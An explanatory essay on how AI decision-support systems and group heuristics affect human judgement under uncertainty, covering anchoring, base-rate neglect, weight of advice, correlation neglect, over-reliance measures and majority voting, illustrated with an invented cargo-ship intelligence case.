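# How AI Decision Support and Group Shortcuts Affect Human Judgement Under Uncertainty

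## Judgement under uncertainty, mental shortcuts and decision aids

Judgement under uncertainty means estimating or deciding when the available evidence does not settle the answer. Doctors do it when they read ambiguous scans, juries when witnesses conflict, and intelligence analysts in much of their work. They use mental shortcuts and rely on their colleagues, two habits that psychologists have studied for decades. Many now also consult a decision-support system, which is software that gives a prediction, warning or recommendation but leaves the final decision to the person using it.

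Suppose an analyst has until evening to judge whether a cargo ship is carrying weapons parts. (The case is invented, but The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) describes a real one.) She has a cargo declaration listing industrial pumps, some hazy photographs of crates on a quay, a record of port calls, and a tip from a source who has been both right and wrong before. Working alone, she puts the chance at 30 per cent. She then gives the same material to an AI system, which returns a confident paragraph identifying the crates as weapons parts, with a probability of 90 per cent. She raises her estimate to 60 per cent. She has moved half the distance from her first estimate to the advice, so her "weight of advice", the usual measure of how far advice moves someone, is one half. In the afternoon she takes her new estimate to a team meeting. The most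 senior person speaks first and says the ship looks suspicious, three others agree, and the team reports that the ship probably carries weapons parts.

At this point it is hard to tell whether anything has gone wrong. The system may be very good at identifying crates, in which case she should have moved further. The team settled the matter with a group heuristic, a shortcut for reaching a joint judgement, such as following the majority or the most confident member. This can work well when members know different things, but if they had all read the same AI paragraph before the meeting, their agreement added very little to it.

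### Two views of mental shortcuts

A heuristic is a simple rule or mental shortcut that uses only part of the available information. The analyst uses one if she thinks "these look like the crates we seized last year" and bases her judgement on the resemblance.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, compared mental shortcuts to the way people judge distance by eye. Near objects look sharper than far ones, so sharpness is a fair guide to distance. But people often overestimate distances in haze, where everything looks blurred, and often underestimate them in very clear air. These errors are systematic, meaning that they tend to go in the same direction under given conditions. This makes them more harmful than random errors, which tend to cancel out across many judges.

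One of their examples is representativeness, or judging by resemblance. Participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn from a pool of 100 engineers and lawyers, and gave the probability that each person was an engineer. Some were told that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others the reverse. By Bayes' rule, which combines prior odds with new evidence, the two groups' odds should have differed by a factor of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, for every sketch. The groups gave essentially the same answers. Participants used the 70 and 30 correctly when they had no sketch, but even a sketch written to contain no useful information led both groups to say 50 per cent. The analyst could make the same mistake if she looks at the crates and forgets how few ships carry weapons parts. Last year's seizure may also mislead her through what Tversky and Kahneman call availability, which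 is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

Anchoring is the pull of a first number or answer on a later estimate, beyond what its information value justifies. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw a 10 and 45 among those who saw a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The wheel's number carried no information, so any movement towards it was error. An AI system's 90 per cent usually carries some information, so the analyst's move from 30 to 60 may be partly sensible learning and partly anchoring, and the proportions cannot be determined from her final figure.

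Their paper also deals with calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the judgements prove right. If an analyst is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the ships she gives a 70 per cent chance of carrying the parts turn out to carry them. When judges gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98 per cent of the time, the truth fell outside in about 30 per cent of problems, and this was true of experts and beginners alike. Calibration also depended partly on how the question was asked, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a fixed trait of the analyst. People asked to name a value that the true figure had only a 10 per cent chance of exceeding (or falling below) were overconfident, since those events happened 24 per cent of the time. Other people, who were given such values and asked for the odds, erred in the opposite direction, giving an average probability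 of 34 per cent to events that happened 26 per cent of the time.

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) describe heuristics as efficient processes that ignore information, and argue that using less information, computation and time can improve accuracy. The reason is statistical. Suppose a formula weighs twenty features of a ship, with weights estimated from forty past inspections. With so many weights and so few cases, the formula will fit chance patterns in those forty ships as well as patterns that hold in general, and it will apply both to the next ship. A rule that uses one or two good features misses some real patterns but is much less likely to learn false ones. Which rule is more accurate depends on how much past data there is, how noisy it is, and whether the world stays the same. Gigerenzer and Brighton use the term "ecological rationality" for the study of where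 a given rule succeeds or fails, and why.

The two camps disagree less than their reputations suggest. Tversky and Kahneman themselves called heuristics "quite useful". They mostly compared people's answers with the laws of probability, on questions designed to expose a gap, whereas Gigerenzer and Brighton care about how well a rule predicts in the environment where someone uses it. In security analysis, the small number of confirmed cases favours simple rules, but smugglers can learn a simple rule and pack their crates to evade it.

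Following an AI system's answer is also a heuristic, since it uses one piece of information and ignores the rest. By Gigerenzer and Brighton's standard, it is a good rule only where the system is accurate enough, and users often do not know whether that is true in their situation.

### What a decision aid gives its user

Decision-support systems give advice in several forms. For the ship, the output might be a label ("suspicious"), a score (0.83), a ranking (fourth of the 200 vessels due in port this week), or a written answer from a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Much of the research concerns the simpler forms. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that studies of reliance on AI surged around 2020 and typically tested systems that predict a label.

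A written answer differs from an alarm in ways that probably matter. An alarm makes one claim, so people can count how often it is false. A paragraph about a ship might make ten claims, perhaps eight of them true, and give reasons for them. Its content also depends on how the analyst phrased her question. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a language-model assistant with a dashboard for industrial tasks, draws on an earlier exploratory study by the same team. That study suggested that the assistant can take less effort to use than a dashboard but may make it harder to inspect the basis of its answers and trace how the data led to a decision.

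An AI's explanation does not necessarily help the reader catch its mistakes. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree more with an AI system whether or not it was correct. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports partial exceptions from a large experiment, in which people followed wrong answers less when the answers cited sources or when the explanation visibly contradicted itself. An analyst gets no such warning from a wrong paragraph that is fluent and consistent.

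Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of searching for and checking information oneself. It can lead to a commission error, which is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when the analyst reports weapons parts because the paragraph did. It can also lead to an omission error, which is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Omission errors are easier to overlook with written answers than with a silent alarm, because there is always some text to read. If the paragraph leaves out that the photographed crates were still on the quay after the ship had sailed, and the analyst never compares the dates, she makes an omission error while feeling well informed.

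Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount a machine's advice even when it is known to be better than the alternative. For example, an analyst might see the system misread one manifest in March and ignore it from then on, even though its record is better than her own.

### Advice and response

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or not, which gives four outcomes.

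| | She follows the advice | She does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. These terms describe what happened, whereas automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies that help to explain it. The analyst can over-rely without automation bias if she checks all the evidence she has and it happens to support the wrong advice. Trust is an attitude and differs from reliance, since a person with ten minutes left to decide may follow a system she does not trust.

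Researchers fill in the table differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten look only at the advice and the final decision. Under that method, if the analyst believed from the start that the ship carried weapons parts and the system wrongly agreed, her final answer counts as over-reliance, even though she would have given it without the advice. Another ten studies also use her first answer and count only the cases where it differed from the system's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the possible outcomes. If she was right and the advice was wrong, she can keep her answer or switch to the system's, and only switching is over-reliance. If she was wrong and the advice was right, she can switch or keep her wrong answer. This method comes closer to measuring the effect of the advice. Because studies use different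 methods, their over-reliance rates may not be comparable.

Both kinds of error have to be counted together. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, treat the checking of AI output as a detection task, with a formula from signal detection theory (the statistics of telling a signal from noise):

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Here H is the share of wrong items that the person corrects, F is the share of right items that she changes by mistake, and Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. The same calculation works for whole pieces of advice. An analyst who rejects 80 per cent of wrong advice and 20 per cent of right advice has a d′ of about 1.7. A colleague who rejects 90 per cent of both has a d′ of zero, which means he cannot tell good advice from bad. A study that reported only over-reliance would still rank him above the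 analyst, because he accepts less wrong advice.

The two errors may not be equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that a community health worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. Rejecting a correct answer is the less harmful error only if the fallback is decent. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, with potentially fatal results. For the ship, one error could mean boarding an innocent vessel and the other could mean letting the parts through. Reliance rates don't measure which is worse, so that judgement falls to whoever gives the orders.

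### What one outcome can and cannot show

Suppose a navy boards the ship and finds pumps. The team was wrong, and the analyst's acceptance of the advice counts as over-reliance in the table, but she may still have judged well. Say the system is right in 90 of 100 comparable cases and she, alone, is right in 70. If she cannot tell which ten answers are wrong, her best policy is to follow the system every time, which will produce ten over-reliance errors. If she had overridden it on a hunch and been right, her decision would count as appropriate reliance, even though acting on such hunches would be a poor policy for the next hundred ships.

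Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes two standards for appropriate reliance. Under the outcome-graded standard, reliance is appropriate if the person accepts a recommendation that proves correct or rejects one that proves wrong. Under the strategy-graded standard, it is appropriate if the person defers whenever the system is expected to perform better than she would. Fok and Weld consider the outcome-graded definition problematic because it means judging a decision by something nobody knew at the time. The objection has merit, but the strategy-graded standard is hard to apply because someone must know how accurate both the system and the analyst are on similar cases, and a system that does well on clear photographs may do badly on hazy ones. Most experimenters instead measure outcomes over many cases, which is reasonable as long as nobody uses a single outcome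 to judge a single decision.

Probabilities raise the same problem. Finding a hold full of pumps does not refute her 60 per cent estimate, which left a 40 per cent chance of pumps. Only a long run of judgements can test it. If a perfectly calibrated analyst gives each of twenty separate ships a 70 per cent chance of carrying weapons parts, about fourteen will carry them, but anything from ten to eighteen would be unremarkable. Few analysts get twenty confirmed answers to the same sort of question. Tversky and Kahneman added that people do not naturally group their past judgements by stated probability, so they rarely discover their own miscalibration even when they do get the answers.

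### The kinds of evidence

Theory provides a standard for how much weight people should give advice, based on how accurate each party is and how far their errors overlap. Laboratory experiments show how people actually treat advice. The experimenter knows the right answers, decides when the advice will be wrong, and assigns people to conditions at random, so a difference between conditions can be attributed to the advice. The results are harder to apply to working analysts. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI system. Twenty also made participants commit to an answer before seeing the advice. This helps measurement but may change how people treat the advice, and an analyst in a hurry may well consult the AI system first.

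Experiments with groups have the same strengths, but their samples tend to be small because five people who deliberate together yield only one joint judgement. Trials of remedies, such as warnings or a forced pause, can show that a remedy changed behaviour. To show that it improved judgement, they must measure both kinds of error, because a remedy can reduce one kind while increasing the other, as the example of the colleague with a d′ of zero illustrates.

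Studies of soldiers, officials and analysts use the right participants, though usually with an invented scenario and no career at stake. Surveys record what people say they would do. Interviews can uncover practices that no experimenter thought to test, but they are a poor guide to how common those practices are. An incident report can establish that a failure is possible in a real organisation. It cannot give a rate, because the failures that come to light are unrepresentative and nobody reports the ordinary cases in which an analyst follows good advice. Reviews can show whether a finding holds across many studies, but they share the limitations of the experiments they collect, which use novices and simulated systems and define over-reliance differently.

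## Theory: how much weight advice should get

Experimenters can measure how far people move towards advice, but they cannot judge whether that is too far or not far enough without knowing how far people should have moved. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the ship carries weapons parts, Bayes' rule gives the correct amount of movement. For a numerical estimate, the correct weight on the advice is the one that minimises the expected error. In both cases, the overlap between the person's errors and the system's is usually the hardest thing to determine.

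### Bayes' rule and a single alarm

Bayes' rule is simplest when written with odds. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 10 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

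Suppose 10 per cent of the ships on a route carry weapons parts (the base rate). A system sounds an alarm for 80 per cent of the ships that carry parts (its hit rate) and for 10 per cent of those that do not (its false-alarm rate). An alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of 8. It raises the odds that a ship carries parts from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47 per cent. Counting ships gives the same result. Out of 1,000 ships, 100 carry parts and 80 of them set off the alarm, while 900 carry none and 90 of those set it off, so 80 of the 170 alarms, or 47 per cent, are correct.

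People who neglect the base rate, as Tversky and Kahneman's participants did with the engineers and lawyers, estimate a much higher chance. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues describe two forms of this error in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*. One is to start as if both possibilities were equally likely, which here gives odds of 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. The other is to confuse the share of guilty ships that set off the alarm with the share of alarms that come from guilty ships, which gives 80 per cent. Either way, the analyst reports a strong case when the true chance is slightly below even.

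Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The system classifies 890 of the 1,000 ships correctly, so its supplier could truthfully advertise 89 per cent accuracy, but an analyst who called every ship innocent would be correct for 900. The alarm is still useful because it raises the probability that a ship carries weapons parts from 10 to 47 per cent. That may well justify a closer look, but it does not justify reporting that the ship probably carries them.

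All this assumes that the analyst knows the system's hit rate and false-alarm rate, which she usually doesn't when the advice is a paragraph from a language model. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (DGP stands for data-generating process, here whatever produces the advice), note that without such knowledge there is no single correct Bayesian answer unless she adds further assumptions. She can at least try several false-alarm rates. If the rate were 30 per cent instead of 10, the alarm would raise the probability only to 23 per cent, and if it were 2 per cent, to 82.

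### A second system and double counting

Suppose a second system, with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, also flags the ship. If its errors are independent of the first system's, the analyst can multiply the odds by 8 again, which gives 64 to 9, or a probability of about 88 per cent. Independence here means that the first system's alarm does not make the second's more likely, either among guilty ships or among innocent ones. The second system therefore flags 64 of the 80 guilty ships that the first flagged, and 9 of the 90 innocent ones.

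If the second system repeats the first system's errors, perhaps because both were trained on the same data, it flags all 170 ships again and the probability stays at 47 per cent. If it copies the first system on a random half of the ships and classifies the rest independently, the probability is 59 per cent.

An analyst who says 88 per cent when the second alarm is a copy has counted the same evidence twice. Economists call this correlation neglect. It can also happen when a person consults a single system. In the cargo ship example, the analyst's first estimate of 30 per cent already reflected the photographs and the tip, and the AI system then read the same material. If she treats its answer as fresh evidence, she counts that material twice, once in her 30 per cent and again in the system's 90 per cent. The system may have read the photographs better than she did, so its answer should still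 get some weight, but less than a second set of photographs would.

Overlap between two opinions can matter a great deal when the condition being judged is rare. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects 0.1 per cent of patients. A doctor and an AI system each catch 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy patients. One positive opinion raises the probability of disease to only 6.5 per cent, but two independent ones raise it to 83.1 per cent, which could trigger treatment when neither opinion would alone. If both opinions rested on the same X-ray and were wrong about the same patients, the probability would stay at 6.5 per cent after the second.

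Extra advice never lowers a person's expected accuracy if she accounts correctly for the overlap between the system's evidence and her own, but it can if she ignores that overlap, an error called correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the system's pieces of evidence that the person already has. They find that when it exceeds one half, a weak enough system makes a person who neglects correlation less accurate than she would be alone. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to people who discount the system's output. With an overlap of 0.9 and no discount, a system lowers her accuracy if it has less than 80 per cent as much evidence as she does. If she gives its output half weight, the threshold falls to 60 per cent, so some distrust can partly make up for double counting.

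Double counting does little harm to her yes-or-no decisions in this model. By Kong and colleagues' formula, a person who is right 76 per cent of the time alone would drop to about 75 per cent at worst with an overlap of 0.9 and no discount. Double counting can distort her stated probabilities far more, as the difference between 47 and 88 per cent shows. It therefore matters more for an analyst who has to report how sure she is than for one who only has to pick a side.

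The correlation between sources is often unknown. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) looked for the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff when each source is well understood but the correlation between them could be anything. If there are two possible states and two possible actions, such as boarding the ship or letting it pass, that strategy uses one source and ignores the others. This is a very cautious standard. An analyst with good reason to think her two systems rely on different sensors would lose most of what the second one offers if she followed it.

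### The best weight for a numerical estimate

The weight of advice, which was one half in the example of the cargo ship, has a simple formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the analyst puts the cargo at 400 tonnes, the system estimates 500, and she settles on 430, her weight of advice is 0.3, because she moved 30 of the 100 tonnes towards the system's estimate. The ratio is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. It is undefined when the advice equals her first estimate, and erratic when the two are close.

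To find the best weight, suppose that both estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many cases. Let σₚ be the spread (standard deviation) of the person's errors, σₐ the spread of the AI system's, and ρ the correlation between them. With a weight w on the advice, the final estimate is (1 − w) times the first estimate plus w times the advice, and its expected squared error is

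(1 − w)²σₚ² + w²σₐ² + 2w(1 − w)ρσₚσₐ

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that minimises it:

w* = (σₚ² − ρσₚσₐ) / (σₚ² + σₐ² − 2ρσₚσₐ)

Suppose the analyst's errors have a spread of 20 tonnes and the system's have a spread of 10. If the errors are independent, the best weight on the system's advice is 400/500, or 0.8. The analyst is less accurate, but her estimate should still get a fifth of the weight because her errors partly cancel the system's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the advice is (400 − 100)/(500 − 200), or 1.0, and she should drop her own estimate.

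An example helps explain the second result by showing how such a correlation could arise. Suppose she has one noisy reading of the cargo's weight, and the system averages four equally noisy readings, one of which is hers. Averaging four readings halves the spread from 20 to 10, and the shared reading produces a correlation of 0.5. The system's average already includes her reading at its proper weight, so moving back towards her own estimate would count that reading twice. If the correlation were higher, the formula would give a weight above 1, which means going past the advice, away from her first estimate. This is sensible only if the correlation is known very well.

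The table gives the spread of the final errors, in tonnes, for different weights.

| Weight of advice | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.3 | 14.3 | 15.7 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Giving advice a weight of 0.5, which research often treats as rational, is best only if the adviser and the recipient are equally accurate. In the table, an analyst who splits the difference does worse than one who adopts the system's number. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) reports that people typically move only about 30 per cent of the way towards the advice. A fairer test than comparing that figure with 0.5 is to work out the best weight for each pair of adviser and recipient. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino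 and colleagues, 2026) did this and found that people gave artificial advisers a weight of about 0.36 when equal accuracy made 0.5 the best weight. Without such a benchmark, an average weight is hard to interpret. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports a mean of 0.41 for AI advice on pension portfolios, which could be too little or too much depending on how good the advice and the investors' own choices were.

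The optimal formula is also weak in practice because someone has to estimate the spreads and the correlation from past cases. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports that theoretically optimal weights perform poorly in practice and that forecasters have repeatedly found simple combinations to beat sophisticated ones. Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument about formulas with too many weights and too few cases probably explains part of this. But the exact weight often matters little. With independent errors and spreads of 20 and 10, any weight between 0.6 and 1.0 does at least as well as the system alone. An unnoticed bias matters more. If the system's estimates were always 15 tonnes too high, the best weight would fall from 0.8 to 0.55.

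Correlation also limits what an analyst can gain by asking more sources. The average of n equally accurate estimates, each pair with correlation ρ, is worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten estimates are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth less than two. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* similarly concludes that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly when sources are positively dependent.

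### Is over-reliance a form of base-rate neglect?

Mikhaylova and colleagues propose that people who receive an AI suggestion often fail to combine it with what they already knew about the case. Instead, they treat the system's reliability as the probability that its suggestion is true. Their proposal draws on older research on judgement, in which people seemed to assess how good the evidence was when they should have assessed how likely the outcome was. When told that the evidence was weak, people in that research became less confident in their prediction but did not move it towards the base rate.

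If an experimenter raises the base rate from 10 to 50 per cent without changing the system, the correct probability after an alarm rises from 47 to 89 per cent. The proposal predicts that people who neglect the base rate will give the same answer both times, which will be roughly right when the event is common but badly wrong when it is rare.

It may also explain how a better system could lead to worse judgements, a possibility that Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2026) raise in *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Suppose a system's hit rate rises from 80 to 95 per cent while its false-alarm rate stays at 10. The correct answer after an alarm rises only from 47 to 51 per cent, but someone who mistakes the hit rate for the answer now says 95 instead of 80, so their error grows from 33 points to 44. If the false-alarm rate had fallen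 to 2 per cent instead, the correct answer would be 82 and their answer of 80 would be nearly right. The effect on judgement therefore depends on which rate improves, and a headline accuracy figure would not show that.

However, base-rate neglect does not easily explain omission errors. When the system in the example stays silent, the probability that a ship carries parts falls to 2.4 per cent. Someone who ignored the base rate and started from even odds would put it at 18 per cent. She would therefore worry too much when the system is silent, which is the opposite of what people do when they make omission errors.

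Research on advice raises another difficulty. If people generally ignored their prior beliefs, we would expect them to give advice too much weight, but on average they give it too little. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* describes the evidence on base rates as mixed, with people sometimes underweighting and sometimes overweighting them, but finds that people in studies of advice consistently favour their own prior view. The two findings are compatible if people treat a statistic about ships in general differently from an opinion they have formed themselves. The proposal would then apply mainly to users who have not yet formed an opinion, such as an analyst who opens the system's answer before the file.

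A rival explanation is that people over-rely on AI to save effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests that people weigh the effort of doing the task themselves, or of checking the AI, against what they would gain by it. If so, over-reliance should fall when checking becomes easier or when a correct answer earns more, even if the base rate stays the same. But effort may not fully explain over-reliance. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used what participants learned from the task as a sign of how hard they had thought, and found essentially no correlation between learning and over-reliance (r = 0.008). Because learning is an indirect measure of effort, this result weakens the effort explanation but does not refute it.

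Limited attention is a separate cause of error. An analyst with forty files open may not notice the date on a photograph, even if she is willing to check it and understands probability well. Mikhaylova and colleagues trace the earliest accounts of over-reliance to studies of operators who became complacent while monitoring automated controls. Inattention explains omission errors well. If it is the cause, people should do better with fewer tasks. Base-rate neglect, by contrast, should persist even when someone has only one file, plenty of time and the base rate printed at the top.

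Finally, people may follow wrong advice because they reasonably believe that the system is better than they are. An observer who only sees them accept a wrong answer cannot tell this from a bias. Mikhaylova and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from a study of forensic decisions and concluded that a person's biased reasoning can appear in some cases and not others, instead of being a stable tendency. This fits their theory, but it could also happen if people checked the advice when checking was easy, or deferred when they thought a case was beyond them. Base-rate neglect is most convincing as an explanation of why people believe alarms about rare events, but it covers too little to be a general theory of over-reliance.

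### When following an imperfect system is rational

An analyst who is right about 70 of 100 ships, and can't tell which answers are wrong, does best to defer every time to a system that is right about 90. Deferring changes the analyst's answer only when the two disagree. If their errors are independent, they disagree about 34 ships, and the system is right about 27 of those, or 79 per cent.

Some researchers have proposed that people should match their reliance to a system's accuracy, so that if it is right 80 per cent of the time, they follow it in about 80 per cent of cases. Mikhaylova and colleagues object that this works only if people know when to follow the system. On yes-or-no questions, someone who follows such a system in a random 80 per cent of cases and gives the opposite answer in the rest is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent if she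 always followed it.

A little skill at spotting errors is not enough either. Suppose the analyst and the system disagree in 100 cases, and the system is right in 80 of them. She has a hunch that the system is wrong in 30 cases and overrides it in those, and she is correct in ten. Her hunches are informative, since the system is wrong in a third of the cases where she has one and in only a seventh of the rest. Yet she ends up right 70 times, ten fewer than if she had always deferred. By the usual count, she accepted half of the wrong advice and rejected a quarter of the right advice, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that her main problem was over-reliance and train her to be more sceptical.

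Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, designed their definition to avoid such contradictions. They look only at cases where the person and the system disagree, and compare how often she sides with the system to how often a rational decision-maker with the same information would. They separate reliance loss, which comes from siding with the system too often or too seldom overall, from discrimination loss, which comes from siding with it in the wrong cases. In this example, if she has only her hunches to go on, the entire loss of ten is reliance loss, caused by under-reliance. Like Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard, this definition is hard to apply outside an experiment.

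In this example, she can improve on the system by overriding it only when it is more likely wrong than right in that particular case, assuming that both mistakes are equally bad. If the system is right in 80 per cent of disagreements, the odds that it is wrong start at 1 to 4, so she needs further evidence that is more than four times as probable if the system is wrong as if it is right. If the system is right in 90 per cent of disagreements, that evidence must be more than nine times as probable.

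Such evidence has to be private, meaning that the system has not already used it. Kong and colleagues show that a rational person with an AI system is more accurate than either alone unless the system's evidence already includes all of hers. Their result assumes that her evidence varies in strength, so that she is sometimes sure enough to overrule the system. Someone who is always mildly confident may have independent information but never enough reason to change a decision.

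Private information can be a different way of reading the same material, or the knowledge that the system does badly with hazy photographs. People can also get it by reading the system's reasoning. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between people's answers and those of a fairly weak language model, using only the person's stated confidence and the model's accuracy on each question. The rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the real people, who could also read the model's answer and judge whether it made sense.

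For the cargo ship, a phone call to the port might be enough to justify overruling the system. The analyst has good reason to do so if the harbour master tells her that the photographed crates are still on the quay and she knows that the system had no access to that fact. If the system had already taken the harbour master's report into account, she would be counting the same evidence twice.

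## Groups without AI: shortcuts for reaching a joint judgement

A team that has to give one answer can vote, average its members' estimates, defer to one person, follow whoever spoke first, or talk until everyone agrees. These group heuristics save effort by leaving out some information. For instance, a vote leaves out how sure people are, and deference leaves out everyone's judgement except one person's. Whether a team is more accurate than its members depends largely on how much their errors overlap, which also determined how much a second AI system helped.

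### Majority rule

Suppose five analysts are each right 70 per cent of the time about whether a ship carries weapons parts, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 31 per cent, because there are ten ways to choose the three. The chance for exactly four is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3, or 36 per cent, and for all five it is 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent. The majority is therefore right 84 per cent of the time. With fifteen such analysts, it would be right 95 per cent of the time.

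This result is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, state that it assumes equally accurate voters, independent decisions, a simple majority, and even odds beforehand between the two options. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each of five analysts is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 32 per cent of the time.

Shared errors shrink the gain and can remove it. Suppose some ships come with a doctored photograph that fools every analyst, but each analyst still judges 70 per cent of all ships correctly. If a fifth of the ships have such a photograph, each analyst must judge 87.5 per cent of the others correctly. The table shows the majority's accuracy, assuming that errors on the other ships are independent.

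| Share of ships that fool everyone | One analyst | Majority of five | Majority of fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 84% | 95% |
| 10% | 70% | 83% | 89% |
| 20% | 70% | 79% | 80% |
| 30% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the bottom row, fifteen analysts do no better than one. They would also all agree about every ship, which an outsider could easily mistake for strong confirmation.

Some teams require more than a simple majority. *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule* reports an experiment in which each group member looked at a noisy display and voted on whether it contained a signal. Groups of five or seven did best with a simple majority and worse with stricter rules. The example of the five independent analysts shows why. If they report weapons parts only when all five agree, they will catch just 17 per cent of the guilty ships, though they will accuse only 0.2 per cent of the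 innocent ones. The strict rule may still suit a navy that considers a wrongful boarding far worse than a missed shipment.

In *The Robust Beauty of Majority Rules in Group Decisions*, Hastie and Kameda compared nine decision rules in simulations and then with people. According to Cognition and Culture's *Long live the majority!*, the simulated group members used imperfect cues to guess which of ten patches held the most resources. Choosing the patch with the most votes worked about as well as averaging everyone's estimates for every patch, which takes much more effort. Both rules regularly beat following the member with the best record. Psychology students who did a similar task produced similar results. However, the members never talked to each other, and they were all equally skilled, so the member with the best record was not a real expert.

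Discussion can improve on a vote, though perhaps not by much. Collins, in *Group decision making*, reports a 1938 study by Thorndike in which people answered questions alone and then in groups. When most members had started with the right answer, the group gave it 79 per cent of the time. When most had started with a wrong answer, the group still found the right one 44 per cent of the time. Overall, a vote would have got 62 out of 100 questions right, and discussion got about 66. Discussion helps most when one member can prove an answer to the others, as in a mathematical puzzle, but few questions in intelligence work allow such proof.

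The accuracy of a majority vote also depends on how each member decides beforehand. Reimer and Hoffrage (2003), in *Information Aggregation in Groups*, simulated a committee of four that chose the best of three job candidates by majority vote, using up to twenty yes-or-no cues about each. Either every member added up all the cues, or every member looked at the most reliable cue first and went on to the next only to break a tie. When most cues were fairly reliable, committees that added up the cues were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for those that started with the best cue. When a few cues were much better than the rest, committees that added up the cues were right 55 per cent of the time, and those that started with the best cue 73 per cent. Reimer and Hoffrage (2006), in *The ecological rationality of simple group heuristics*, found the same pattern in a larger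 set of simulations.

The result supports Gigerenzer and Brighton's view that ignoring information can improve accuracy, but the simulated members had a large advantage because they all knew exactly how reliable each cue was. Voting added almost nothing to either strategy, because four members with the same facts and the same strategy made the same choice. Voting helped noticeably only when members picked their cues at random, raising accuracy from 70 to 77 per cent where cues were reliable.

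### Averaging, and seeing other people's estimates

A team can estimate a quantity by averaging its members' estimates. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) cites Francis Galton's 1907 report that the median guess of nearly 800 visitors to a fair came within nine pounds of an ox's dressed weight. It also states that a panel's average forecast is nearly always better than the forecast of its average member.

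Averaging estimates helps when their errors are in opposite directions. Suppose a ship carries 400 tonnes and two analysts estimate 380 and 460. Their errors are 20 and 60 tonnes, but their average of 420 is off by only 20. If they had estimated 420 and 460, the average would be off by 40, the same as their average error. Averaging is therefore a safe choice for someone who can't tell which analyst is better, but it can't correct a mistake everyone makes in the same direction.

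Experimental results differ on whether groups become more accurate when members see each other's estimates before giving a final one. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions and let them revise their answers several times. Those who saw others' estimates moved closer together and grew more confident, but the groups did not become more accurate. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested more than 1,300 people. The average estimate became more accurate when everyone had equal influence, but often became less accurate when one central person had most of the influence.

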